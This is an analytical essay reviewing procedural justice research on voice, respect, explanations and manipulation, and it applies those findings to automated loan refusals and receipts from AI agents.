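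Avery and Quiñones (2002), in *Disentangling the effects of voice*, ran a simulation in which 102 undergraduates helped design an orientation week. Students who felt they had more opportunity to speak thought the procedure was fairer, even after controlling for the opportunity the researchers had actually given them. The relationship between speaking and perceived fairness depended on whether speaking had any influence. Perceived fairness was lowest among students who had no official opportunity to speak, felt they had little, and still spoke a lot without any effect.

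The lowest ratings came from students who were denied a say and spoke anyway. The nearest case among loan applicants would be someone whose bank offers no way to comment and who sends three long messages to its general address. The students also chose how much to say, so the most talkative may have been the most annoyed to begin with. The result therefore doesn't show that useless speech makes everyone feel worse, but it is hard to explain if speaking is satisfying in itself.

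The best test outside the laboratory involved coal miners with real grievances. Shapiro and Brett (1993), in *Comparing Three Processes Underlying Judgments of Procedural Justice*, studied 158 miners whose cases went either to mediation or to arbitration, where the third party imposes a decision. They compared three accounts of the miners' fairness judgements: an instrumental one, a non-instrumental one, and one that stressed how the mediator or arbitrator carried out the procedure. All three helped to explain the judgements under both procedures, except that the instrumental account explained nothing among miners who had won.

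That exception makes sense if winners have no reason to wonder whether they had enough influence. Instrumental concerns did matter to the miners who lost, and a refused applicant is in the same position. But the non-instrumental account also held for those miners, so Shapiro and Brett's results support the instrumental view only as a partial explanation.

These studies measured opinions, but acceptance also includes what people do. *Procedural Justice* (1996), a field study of regulated organisations, compared several aspects of fairness with later changes in compliance. Five of them, including control, consistency and impartiality, were related closely enough to form a single score, but of the five only control had a significant link to compliance. Organisations complied better when their chief executives felt they had some control over how the regulator enforced the rules. This fits the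 instrumental view, because an executive who can negotiate with an inspector probably does have some influence. However, a correlation can't show that the feeling of control caused the compliance.

### What a receipt can change, and when

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, describe Thibaut and Walker's process control as the extent to which people may present evidence on their own behalf "before the decision is made". The timing is the important part of this definition for receipts and explanations.

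The freelancer gets the receipt with the refusal, and even the most faithful explanation would come no sooner. On the instrumental view, the receipt can therefore be useful to her only if it affects a later decision.

How useful it is depends on how much it improves her chances there. Suppose that getting the loan is worth 3,000 euros to her. If she appealed without knowing why the bank refused, she would have a one in ten chance of success. The receipt tells her that the twelve-month income figure was too low, so she sends proof of the operation and her recent invoices, which raises her chance to four in ten. The receipt is then worth

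(0.4 − 0.1) × 3,000 = 900 euros,

less any extra trouble it causes her. If the bank hears no appeals, both chances are zero, and so is the value of the receipt by this route. The same is true if a reviewer looks only at what is already on file, unless the receipt reveals a mistake.

A receipt can improve a person's chances in a later application in the same way, so receipts should matter more to people who face the same system repeatedly. Someone whose AI agent orders supplies every week can read the record of one order and change her instructions before the next. She gains even more if the agent has to stop and ask, as Farley's format allows, because she then sees the record before the agent places the order. Her power to approve or refuse the order is decision control.

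A bank could use the same timing by telling the freelancer that it intends to refuse her because of her twelve-month income and giving her a week to reply. The message might have the same wording as an explanation sent after the refusal, but if the bank considers her reply, she has process control because she can still add to the evidence. An experiment that compares explanations only by their wording would miss this difference.

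A receipt might help her before the decision in one way, because a bank that knows it will have to sign its reasons and hand them over may take more care. She could reasonably want receipts for this, but the better result would come from the bank's caution, not from any control she has.

This reasoning doesn't require a human decider. Thibaut and Walker studied how control is divided between the parties and whoever decides, and they applied their findings beyond courtrooms, to disputes over disability benefits and the dismissal of teachers. If a letter about an operation is as likely to change a program's decision as a loan officer's, an applicant should value the chance to send it just as much in either case.

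She may not believe that it would. Many people probably doubt that software can interpret a surgeon's letter, and often they will be right. Applicants may rate a decision as less fair when they learn that a machine made it, which researchers call the human-automation fairness gap. This gap would count against the instrumental view only if it remained when people expected to have as much influence over the machine as over a person. An experiment that changes the decider without measuring expected influence can't settle the question.

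The instrumental view also implies that a bank should expect more appeals as its receipts become more useful to applicants, which the bank may not welcome. An applicant who gets a bare refusal may give up because she doesn't know what to argue. If a receipt shows her that she has a good case, and the bank has to hear it, she has a reason to appeal.

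## The view that being heard matters because it shows respect

A bank that hears an applicant out before refusing her has at least shown her respect. The social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler built this observation into a theory that they first called the group-value model and later the relational model. People get part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, such as a country, a firm or a profession. They can rarely ask a group what it thinks of them, so they infer it from how the group's authorities treat them. Lind and colleagues write that people call a procedure fair when it reassures them that the group will not exclude them or make them second-class members.

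In his field research on legal authorities, Tyler divided this reassurance into three judgements: whether the authority is neutral, whether its intentions are good, and whether it treats the person as having standing, meaning as a full member with a member's rights. A chance to speak is evidence of standing in particular, because people don't usually ask for the views of someone they think lacks it.

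This theory predicts that voice should matter most when the authority represents a group the person cares about. The freelancer may take a refusal by a tax office or a court as a sign of her standing among her fellow citizens. If she sees her bank as just a lender, she may not care much about its opinion of her.

### Speaking when the decision is already made

The espionage trial could not show whether people wanted influence or just liked being heard. In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley separated these motives by varying when people could speak.

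The participants were undergraduates who had to draw up class schedules, and an experimenter set a goal for how many they should complete. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal. Others could comment only after hearing the goal and learning that it would not change. The rest had no chance to comment.

Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke after it and then those who never spoke. On a purely instrumental account, speaking after the decision should be no better than not speaking, because neither can change the decision. The late speakers' ratings are therefore the main evidence that people want something from voice besides influence.

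Influence still seems to have mattered, since students rated the procedure fairer when they spoke before the decision. But asking for someone's opinion before deciding is also more respectful than asking afterwards, so respect could explain part of the difference too.

The researchers also asked the students how much control they felt they had. These ratings accounted for some, but not all, of the effect of voice on fairness. That result is weaker evidence than the timing, because a few questionnaire items measure a feeling of control imperfectly, so adjusting for them does not remove all of the influence of perceived control. Some of the late speakers may also have hoped that a good enough argument would change the goal, despite what the experimenter had told them.

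Lind, Kanfer and Earley also tested the effect of information, which bears on explanations. Students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information, or none, and relevant information also raised the fairness ratings. People can evidently consider a procedure fairer because they know more, even without a say in it. But the fairness ratings don't show that the information made anyone feel more in control.

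The stakes were also low. A student who disliked the goal had to put up with it for one session, whereas a refused loan can affect someone for years. If a bank refused the freelancer a loan and then rang to ask what she thought of the process, she might be pleased or furious.

### Believing that someone listened

Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick had already found signs of the same effect in 1985, in more realistic settings. They asked defendants about the courts and students about their teachers, and ran an experiment with written scenarios. People who felt they had been able to present their case thought better of the authority, even when they felt they had little control over the decision. The researchers called this a value-expressive effect because people seemed to value expressing themselves whether or not it changed anything.

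In 1987 Tyler studied when this effect occurs, using interviews with Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. He tested four possible conditions and found that the chance to speak did little for people unless they believed the authority had considered their views. The other three conditions were not necessary.

This condition makes the relational view more plausible, since inviting someone to speak and then ignoring them isn't respectful. But it also fits the instrumental view, because a judge who considers an argument might be persuaded by it. Believing "she considered what I said" is therefore close to believing "I had a chance", and the interviews can't easily separate the two.

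The late speakers in the goal-setting experiment are harder to explain in this way. They don't quite fit Tyler's condition, because the experimenter had no decision left to make when he heard their views. Perhaps they felt that he took them seriously as people even though he could not act on what they said. A manager does something similar when she listens to a complaint about a decision she can't reverse.

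Tyler's condition suggests that an explanation can also show people that their input was considered, which the instrumental view misses. Suppose the freelancer had been able to send the bank a letter about her operation, and the bank, in refusing her, had said that it read the letter but that her income since the operation covered too few months. This would explain the decision and also show her that somebody had considered the letter. A standard paragraph about low income would not show her that. A receipt showing that the system never used the letter could even make things worse.

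People may also differ in why they want a say. *New Developments in Procedural Fairness*, a 2017 digest of research, summarizes an experiment by Werner and Marien in which 702 people judged a decision process described to them. Participants who favoured hierarchy between social groups thought that involving citizens made the process fairer only if they liked the outcome, while those who disliked hierarchy thought it made the process fairer regardless of the outcome. If this holds more widely, the instrumental view may be right about some people and the relational view about others, and averaging across both groups would hide the difference.

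### From feeling respected to obeying

Tyler argued in his book *Why People Obey the Law* that people who feel respected are also more likely to comply, though none of these studies shows this. In his account, fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, meaning entitled to tell them what to do, and they then obey it even when they don't expect punishment. Criminologists call this the process model.

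Surveys have repeatedly found the links that the model predicts. *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* used a national sample of Americans to compare the relational explanation of why fair procedures might make courts legitimate with the explanation that they help courts find the truth and punish justly. Both received some support, but the strongest effect of fair procedure was direct and did not depend on a belief that it produced better verdicts.

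Each respondent reports both how fair the authority is and how legitimate it is, which makes it hard to tell whether one causes the other. Someone who grew up trusting the police may, because of that trust, both remember a traffic stop as polite and obey the law, even if the politeness didn't cause the obedience. Causation could also run the other way if people who often break the law have more hostile encounters with officers.

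In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, the criminologists Nagin and Telep (2020) update a critique they first published in 2017. They accept that perceptions of fairness and legitimacy correlate with compliance, but see little evidence that a policy of treating people more fairly will make them more law-abiding. Their main argument is that people's views of the police are formed over a lifetime by history, culture, family and neighbourhood, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change them much. They reject the interpretation of some readers, including Tyler, that they were complaining that nobody had run the right randomized experiment.

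Nagin and Telep also doubt that legitimacy has much to do with serious crime, since most people think robbery is wrong regardless of how the police behave. They still want officers to treat people fairly, because they think fair treatment has social value whatever its effect on crime.

In his 2017 reply, Tyler largely conceded that there were few experiments on policing, but he argued that experiments and other causal studies in other settings were enough to justify reform. Other defenders of the theory add that laboratory and field findings tend to agree, and that nobody has shown the police to be a special kind of authority.

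This reply assumes that findings about one authority apply to others. The same assumption would let us apply results about judges and managers to lending software, but it is harder to defend there. Nagin and Telep's critique, however, is weaker for a single refused loan than for crime in general. The freelancer may have lifelong opinions about banks, but whether she accepts this refusal could still depend on how this bank treated her.

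### Trials with police officers

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested the process model in a field experiment. They chose 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and randomly assigned half of them to officers who had taken a forty-hour course. The course taught officers to let people speak, to stay neutral, to show respect and to make their own good intentions clear. Officers on the other streets had only half a day's training in patrol tactics and data collection.

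Only 28 officers took part. Observers rode with them on 129 shifts without knowing which officers had taken the course. Officers who had taken it gave people more chance to speak, by about 0.39 standard deviations, and were disrespectful less often. They also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14 per cent lower than on the comparison streets during the nine months of the trial.

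Residents did not come to see the police as more legitimate or more procedurally fair, but they were less likely than residents of the comparison streets to think that officers harassed people or used too much force. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the process model, in which crime falls because legitimacy rises. If the fall in crime was real, it had some other cause.

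The drop in recorded crime may not entirely reflect a drop in actual crime. Calls to the police about crime did not fall significantly, and the difference in recorded crime was no longer significant in the six months after the trial. Officers who make fewer arrests may also file fewer crime reports. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the estimated effect was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests.

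The trial was also a fairly weak test of the relational view, because people can hardly learn their own standing from an encounter they were not part of. The interviewers questioned the first adult they reached in a household, who may never have spoken to an officer who had taken the course. Officers who had not taken it accounted for about half of police time on these streets in Tucson and Cambridge, and almost two fifths in Houston.

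Training can at least change what officers do. In *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025) randomly chose 966 of 1,854 officers and managers in Mexico City for training. The training improved officers' conduct in tests where researchers posed as members of the public. The trial did not measure whether citizens complied more.

Traffic stops are a better test of the relational view because researchers can question the people whom officers treated differently. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, a Queensland study by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, including Tyler, compared an ordinary breath test, which required about twenty seconds of talk, with a longer exchange that followed the principles of procedural justice. The longer exchange improved drivers' views of the encounter and of the police more generally, which is some evidence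 against the argument that single encounters are too minor to matter.

Sahin, Caplan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Procedural Justness of Encounters Through Substantiation (EPJETS)*, report a similar trial in New Jersey with 1,423 drivers, most of them stopped for speeding. At each stop, officers drew a card to decide whether to follow their usual routine or a new script. The script called for a respectful two-way conversation, an explanation of why the police enforced speed limits at that place, crash statistics and maps, and a code for watching the officer's camera footage online.

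On a five-point scale, drivers who got the script scored 4.62 for trust in the police, against 4.47 for the others. They scored 4.43 for feeling a duty to obey, against 4.31. These are small gains on scores that were already high, and only 55 per cent of drivers answered the survey. Sahin and colleagues write that the script improves compliance with police directives, but they measured only what drivers said about obeying.

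The trial also cannot show whether drivers responded to having a say, to the explanation or to the offer of a record. The researchers invited them to answer right after the stop, so most had probably not watched any footage and were responding, at most, to the offer of a record.

Pooling the trials doesn't settle the matter. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* describes a review of 28 studies of police training based on at least one principle of procedural justice. The odds that people reported complying or cooperating were 1.62 times as high with the training as without it. The corresponding figure for legitimacy was 1.58, which was not statistically significant. The two estimates are almost the same size, but the one for legitimacy is less certain, so the results don't show that training changes compliance without changing legitimacy.

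*Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) found the opposite pattern in a vignette experiment with 2,003 American adults. Participants read about a traffic stop, and the officer's treatment of the driver affected how legitimate they thought the police were but not whether they intended to comply. Follow-up checks and participants' own explanations also cast doubt on whether the description worked only in the way the theory says. By contrast, Posch's thesis, which used a Scottish police trial and several online experiments, reports causal evidence for the theory.

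Respectful treatment seems to improve what people say about the authority that treated them, at least when researchers ask soon afterwards. There is less evidence that it changes what people do, and the least certain claim is that it does so by making them see the authority as more legitimate. Even firm evidence of compliance wouldn't settle whether the police should use these methods. As *The limits of procedural justice* argues, a tactic that gets people to comply also needs moral and legal scrutiny.

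### Whether a machine can show respect

Lind and Tyler wrote about judges, police officers and managers, who, unlike lending software, belong to the groups they represent. The relational view allows two opposite predictions about such software.

On one reading, standing comes from whoever makes the decision. Respect is then something one person shows another, and software can't show it, however polite its messages. The freelancer could type out the story of her operation, but she would know that nobody had thought her worth listening to. Speaking would be valuable to her only if it might change the result, so speaking to a machine after the result was fixed would be no better than saying nothing.

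On the other reading, standing comes from the institution. Canales and colleagues point out that citizens almost inevitably take an officer's actions as a reflection of the police, so the officer may matter mainly as a representative. A bank that gives an applicant space to describe her circumstances, and makes sure they count, would show her respect whether an employee or a program reads them. Automating the decision might also insult her, if she takes it to mean she isn't worth ten minutes of an employee's time, but a chance to speak could partly make up for that.

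A version of Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment with both human and machine deciders could distinguish these readings.

| Comparison | If only a person can confer standing | If the institution confers standing |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking too late to a human, against not speaking | Fairer | Fairer |
| Speaking too late to a machine, against not speaking | No difference | Fairer, if people believe the institution takes their views seriously |
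| Speaking in time to a machine, against not speaking | Fairer only if people expect some influence | Fairer even if they expect very little influence |

The test is whether letting people speak improves their rating of a machine when what they say can no longer affect the decision. A finding that people rate machines as less fair overall would fit both readings, since people may dislike automated decisions for many other reasons.

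Tyler's condition would apply to machines too, so people would have to believe that someone or something had considered their views. A bank might find this condition hard to meet because many people may doubt that a program can consider their views. A bank that relies on the institutional reading would probably have to tell applicants who reads their statements and what happens next.

A receipt doesn't let anyone speak, so it lacks the value of a hearing on either reading. On the institutional reading, it might still show respect, because the bank would acknowledge that it owes the applicant an account of what it did.

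The relational view applies less well to delegators. Someone who sends an AI agent to order supplies gives the instructions, and the agent has no authority over her, so she has no reason to read its receipt for signs of her standing in a group.

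## The view that people need information to judge how they are treated

An applicant refused by a bank she has never dealt with before doesn't know whether its managers are honest, or whether it lent to someone with a weaker record. Fairness heuristic theory, which the psychologists Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos developed with colleagues in the 1990s, describes how people respond to this kind of uncertainty. Anyone who submits to an authority risks exploitation and can seldom check its motives, so people rely on something they can observe, usually how the authority makes its decisions. If the procedure looks fair, they assume that the authority probably deserves their trust and that the result is probably fair too.

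In Lind's account, people form this judgement early and interpret later events in light of it. The freelancer may have made up her mind about the bank while filling in its form, before any receipt reached her.

The relational and informational views both hold that people treat a procedure as evidence. On the relational view, an applicant takes a curt refusal as a sign that she doesn't count for much in the group, while on the informational view she takes it as a sign that the bank may have treated her case carelessly or dishonestly. If the informational view is right, an explanation can make a refusal more acceptable even if she has had no say and cannot appeal. The explanation should also matter less once she has better evidence about the bank.

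### Judging a result without knowing what others got

The most direct way to judge a result is to compare it with what other people received. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How Do I Judge My Outcome When I Do Not Know the Outcome of Others?*, tested what happens when people can't make this comparison. They varied the fairness of the procedure and whether participants were told what another participant had received. The procedure influenced people's judgments of their own outcome most when they did not know the other person's. Those who knew could rely on the comparison instead.

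This result supports the informational view more specifically than most evidence on fair procedures does. If people valued a fair procedure only as a sign of respect, it is not obvious why learning about someone else's outcome should make the procedure matter less. Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind reported a similar result for trust in 1998. Having a say affected people's reactions more when they knew nothing about the authority's trustworthiness than when they had reason either to trust or to distrust it.

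Uncertainty may also make fairness matter more for a less logical reason. In the three experiments in *Uncertainty management*, some participants first answered two questions about their thoughts and feelings when they were uncertain. The fairness of a procedure then had a stronger effect on how they felt about their treatment than it had on other participants. Thinking about uncertainty gave them no new reason to doubt the authority, so a lack of information about it can't fully explain the effect. Perhaps fair treatment reassures people who feel unsure, whatever they are unsure about. Someone refused a loan would probably feel unsure both about the lender and more generally.

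The fair process effect is psychologists' name for the general finding that people react better to an outcome when they think the procedure was fair. In a recent study, *External Attributions May Moderate Reactions to Procedural Justice in Legal Contexts*, Ansems, van den Bos and Mak found the effect among 239 people who imagined themselves as defendants in a criminal hearing, though they point to possible limits.

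### Reasons from managers

Employees rarely see how managers reach a decision, so the reason they hear may be most of what they know about the procedure. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reviews two decades of research on such reasons. Much of this research began with Robert Bies and Debra Shapiro. In one of their early studies, business students read about a manager's questionable conduct, and half also read an excuse for it. Those who read the excuse thought the manager fairer. In another, students recalled a boss refusing them something, and they reported less anger if they thought the boss had explained the refusal adequately.

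Bies and Shapiro's 1988 paper, "Voice and Justification", found that having a chance to speak and being given a reason for the decision each separately raised people's ratings of procedural fairness. These early studies also showed that the reason had to seem adequate and sincere. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a consensus that an explanation affects people only through their opinion of it. Much of the field research is hard to interpret because it compares employees' ratings of an explanation with their other attitudes, and earlier trust could shape both. The surveys on policing have the same problem.

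### Two explanations of one pay cut

The psychologist Jerald Greenberg avoided this problem in a field study, *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), by measuring what people did. He worked with a manufacturer that had lost two large contracts and was cutting pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants. A third plant, unaffected by the lost contracts, kept its normal pay.

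Both plants with a pay cut got an explanation, but the first plant's was much fuller. There, the company president spent about ninety minutes with the workers, including about an hour on questions. He showed them charts of the firm's cash flow, said that the cut applied to everyone including him, promised that there would be no layoffs, and repeatedly expressed regret. At the second plant, a vice president spoke for about fifteen minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts and said the cut would last ten weeks, but he didn't apologize, and he took only one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

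Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools, supplies and other stock that the company could not account for each week.

| Plant | Stock missing during the pay cut |
|---|---|
| Pay cut, brief explanation | 8.9% |
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% |
| No pay cut | 3.7% |

The three plants did not differ significantly before or after the cut. Assuming that theft at the other two plants would have matched the third plant's without a cut, it rose by 5.2 percentage points with the brief explanation and by 2.0 with the full one, an increase about three fifths smaller. At the plant with the brief explanation, 12 of the 52 remaining workers (23 per cent) also resigned during the cut, compared with at most 5 per cent at the other plants.

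The workers' ratings of how fair their pay was followed the same pattern. On a scale from 20 to 90, they fell from about 57 to 40 at the plant with the brief explanation. They hardly changed at the other plant, although the workers there had lost just as much money.

This is unusually good evidence that explaining a decision can change behaviour, but only one plant received each kind of explanation. Although Greenberg chose at random which plant got which, he acknowledges that an existing difference between the two, such as stronger norms against stealing in one of them, could have produced the result. The missing stock also can't be traced to individuals, so nobody knows whether the people who felt most underpaid were the ones who stole.

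It is also unclear which part of the president's meeting made the difference. He gave more information than the vice president, but he also showed more concern and held a higher position. The workers could speak during an hour of questions, though too late to affect the cut. The promise of no layoffs was also valuable news in itself. Workers at the other plant, who heard no such promise, may have left because they feared for their jobs.

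Greenberg later tested two of these elements separately in a laboratory. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe the experiment, in which 102 students did a clerical task for fair or unfair pay and then had a chance to take money that wasn't theirs. Greenberg varied how sensitively he treated them and the quality of the information he gave them about how he had set their pay. According to Bobocel and Zdaniuk, the two had additive effects, so explanations helped most when they were both thorough and considerate. Information therefore seems to have its own effect. A receipt could supply some of that information, but the expressions of regret would have to come from elsewhere.

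### Excuses, justifications and empty words

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To Justify or Excuse?*, combined the results of 54 independent samples. They found that explanations had strong effects on fairness judgements, cooperation, retaliation and withdrawal. The effects were larger after unfavourable outcomes and when the decision had economic, relational or moral implications.

PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press summary that relies on a Reuters report, says that employees were about 43 per cent less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they got an adequate explanation. The summary gives neither a starting rate nor the calculation behind the figure. "Retaliation" is also a broad category, since Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that it included anger, blame and stress as well as theft and complaints. The figure is therefore not an estimate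 of the share of appeals that a good letter would prevent.

Shaw and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation. In an excuse, the decision-maker admits that the result is bad but denies responsibility for it. For example, a bank might tell the freelancer that the law forbids it to lend at her recorded income. In a justification, the decision-maker accepts responsibility but argues that the result is less bad than it seems or serves a higher purpose. The bank might instead tell her that it refuses such loans to protect people from debts they can't repay.

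Excuses worked better than justifications on average. Shaw and colleagues had predicted this from fairness theory, which holds that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A believable excuse leaves the applicant with no alternative to compare, because the bank could not have acted otherwise. With a justification, she can still disagree about what the bank should have done, and she may well think that she can manage her own debts.

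Excuses do not always work better than justifications. *Explanations*, a study of customers' reactions to service failures, found that excuses and apologies satisfied people more than justifications did only when people thought the explanation was a good one. *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, an earlier experiment, likewise found that the adequacy of an explanation generally mattered more than its type. Bobocel and Zdaniuk also describe research on companies' replies to complaints, where accepting responsibility worked better than denying it. People who complain have probably already decided whose fault it is, so an excuse that might calm an applicant on the day of the refusal could irritate her once she has appealed.

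Automation makes it easy for a loan officer to tell an applicant that the system declined her and that he can do nothing about it. She may believe him and still blame the bank, which chose the system and set its rules, so the excuse may protect the officer better than the institution. It can also make him look weak. In one experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk report, people who imagined a refusal at work found a manager friendlier but a poorer leader if he shifted responsibility to others.

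Some explanations make a decision seem less fair than no explanation would. In an experiment by Bobocel and Farrell, observers judged a diversity policy less fair when they read an inadequate excuse for it than when they read no explanation. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people bad news with a polite message or an apology that lacked substance. The recipients thought this less fair than bad news with no such message, and were more inclined to suspect manipulation. On the informational view, this reaction is reasonable, because an authority that could give a reason but offers only courtesy gives people some evidence that it has no good reason or would rather not reveal it.

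More detail doesn't always help either. LaHuis, Perreault and Ferguson (2003), in *The Effects of Legitimizing Explanations on Applicants' Perceptions of Fairness*, gave 157 students explanations of two tests of the kind employers use. A general explanation raised fairness ratings for the mental ability test, but a specific one did not. Neither affected ratings of the personality test. The general explanation worked because it led students to think the test measured something relevant. A bank might gain nothing by adding ten fields to its receipt if applicants still couldn't see why twelve-month income predicts repayment.

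People's past experience also affects how they respond to an explanation. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study in which an excuse did not reduce Black respondents' sense of injustice when they considered the mistreatment of a Black victim. The researchers attributed this to the respondents' identification with the victim and their own experience of injustice. Applicants from groups that lenders have often treated badly may have similar reasons to doubt an explanation that others would accept.

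### Why procedures matter more after bad news

Explanations have a larger effect after bad outcomes, and this is one case of a wider pattern. In a review of 45 independent samples, Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that the fairness of a procedure usually affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad. People reacted especially negatively when the procedure was unfair and the outcome was bad.

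Suppose that applicants rate their willingness to accept a bank's decision from 1 to 5. In this example, a clear explanation raises the average by 0.2 points among those who got the loan, from 4.6 to 4.8, and by 1.0 point among those the bank refused, from 2.2 to 3.2. Statisticians call the 0.8-point difference between these effects an interaction. Part of it may come from the scale, because a group that already averages 4.6 has little room to go higher.

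In several of the studies, the procedural factor was an explanation. One studied 173 salaried employees whose firm had frozen their pay for a year. On all five measures, the more hardship the freeze caused, the more their attitudes depended on how well the firm had communicated the reasons for it. Another studied a smoking ban at a financial company with 732 clerical staff. The more employees smoked, the more their acceptance of the ban depended on how thoroughly and considerately the company had presented it.

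The pattern is common, but the count of 45 makes it look more consistent than it is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured too many different reactions. Their table lists a study if it found a significant interaction on at least one major measure, which is a lenient test when a study has many. In one study of workplace discipline, only 5 of 18 possible interactions were significant. They also mention studies that found no interaction on their main measures, including the espionage trial, and a few with the opposite result. Later experiments suggest that the usual pattern appears mainly among people who already trust the authority.

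The interaction also does not favour the informational view over its rivals. Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss four theories that could explain it, including the instrumental and relational ones. All four assume that people look for the meaning of bad or unexpected events. After being refused a loan, one person may study the procedure to estimate her chances next time, and another to find out what the bank thinks of her. Both would react more strongly to the procedure than someone who had received the money.

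Accepting a bad result as fair can harm the person who accepts it. Rejected job candidates who receive a good explanation can end up less confident in their own abilities, according to studies that Bobocel and Zdaniuk review. If the selection was fair, the candidate can blame only herself. Brockner's later paper, *High Procedural Fairness*, examines this exception, in which a fair procedure makes the outcome affect people's opinion of themselves more. A convincing explanation of the refusal might help the freelancer accept her bank's decision but also persuade her that she is bad with money, when in fact she was ill.

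### What follows for explanations and receipts from AI systems

Few applicants know how lending software works, what it decided for others or how often it makes mistakes. On the informational view, evidence about the procedure should matter most when people know this little. Explanations and receipts should therefore raise acceptance most when the system is unfamiliar and the outcome is bad. People who get what they asked for have no unwelcome decision to accept, though they may also rate the procedure as fairer when it is explained.

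None of this involves control, so a receipt should not change people's ratings of voice and influence. If those ratings also rose, the receipt would be having an effect that this theory doesn't explain.

The informational and instrumental views also disagree about when a receipt should matter.

| Change in the situation | Value of a receipt on the instrumental view | Value of a receipt on the informational view |
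|---|---|---|
| The bank stops hearing appeals | Falls, unless she plans to apply again | Stays about the same |
| She deals with the same system many times | Rises, because each record can improve the next attempt | Falls, as she learns how far to trust the system |
| She learns what the bank decided for similar applicants | Rises if the comparison gives her an argument | Falls, because she can judge the result directly |

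Repeated use is probably the easiest of these to study. Someone whose AI agent orders supplies every week may read the first few receipts closely, find the orders correct, and stop looking. On the informational view, she has by then learned what she needed from the receipts, and removing them might not bother her much until something went wrong. On the instrumental view, she should keep reading as long as the receipts help her improve her instructions.

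A receipt can only serve as evidence if its reader understands it, and most applicants could not interpret a digest or a signature. If a consumer group checked these and published its findings, applicants would have a different reason for trust, and their own receipts would matter less to them.

The effect of a receipt also depends on its content. If it shows that the system used the wrong income, or had no field for a change of circumstances, the freelancer learns that the procedure was worse than she thought. The theory predicts that she will then be less willing to accept the refusal than if she had no receipt.

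## The view that a sense of control can be produced without any control

Applicants who can't check how a bank decides have to judge the process by what they can see, such as a courteous letter, a box for comments or a signed receipt. A bank can supply all of these without giving up any power over the decision. The sceptical view is based on this possibility, and it is compatible with most of what the other three views claim. People may well want influence, respect and evidence of honesty, but they react to what they believe they are getting, and a bank may find it cheaper to change what applicants believe than to change how it decides.

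MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword because the desire for voice and dignity helps people live with decisions they dislike but also leaves them open to manipulation by whoever controls the procedure. He links this worry to the older charge of "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep workers from seeing how capitalism treats them. Cohen, for example, argued in 1985 that employers, whose interests conflict with those of their staff, could use a little participation to secure loyalty. Tyler himself wrote with McGraw in 1986 that citizens learn from their culture to look for chances to speak rather than actual control over decisions.

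### A robe and an empty courtroom

MacCoun describes a settlement conference that one of his collaborators attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that the plaintiff would refuse because she was hoping for a proper hearing. So the judge put on a robe, took her to an otherwise empty courtroom, and let her give her account from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that clients would contest fewer claims.

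The plaintiff had more decision control than the freelancer does, since the settlement needed her consent. But she lacked process control, because the lawyers had fixed the terms before she spoke. The judge's robe and the witness chair made up for this well enough that she consented, as the judge hoped. She might not have minded if she only wanted a judge to hear her.

The students who spoke late in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's goal-setting experiment offer firmer support for the sceptics. MacCoun adds that they also felt more in control than those who never spoke, although the researchers had told them that their comments could change nothing. Lind, Kanfer and Earley pointed out that an authority that hides how little people's views count should find it even easier to produce the same feeling.

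Even people with the most to complain about may accept an empty explanation. MacCoun cites research in which members of disadvantaged groups readily accepted placebic explanations of their position, which are worded as reasons but carry no information about the case. But he also describes a survey of union members in which fair procedure was generally associated with accepting a supervisor's decisions, except among those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. Some people evidently don't respond to signs of fairness from an authority they don't regard as theirs.

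### Reasons that say nothing

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested how much the content of a reason matters. An experimenter approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

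| What people heard | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Request and empty reason | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Request and real reason | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but made no difference when it was large. The real reason seemed to help with large favours, though the effect was not quite statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script for minor requests and start paying attention when agreeing would inconvenience them. A refused loan matters far more to the freelancer than a wait at a copier, so this result gives her bank little reason to expect that an empty sentence will satisfy her.

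The effect for small favours also rests on five people out of fifteen. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, counts 1,514 citations of the paper, some of them quite unsceptical, and reports that a search for replications found four studies by Folkes. In the first, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), 82 people at copying machines let someone go ahead of them less often for one kind of reason than for another, so they must have been paying attention to the content of the reason.

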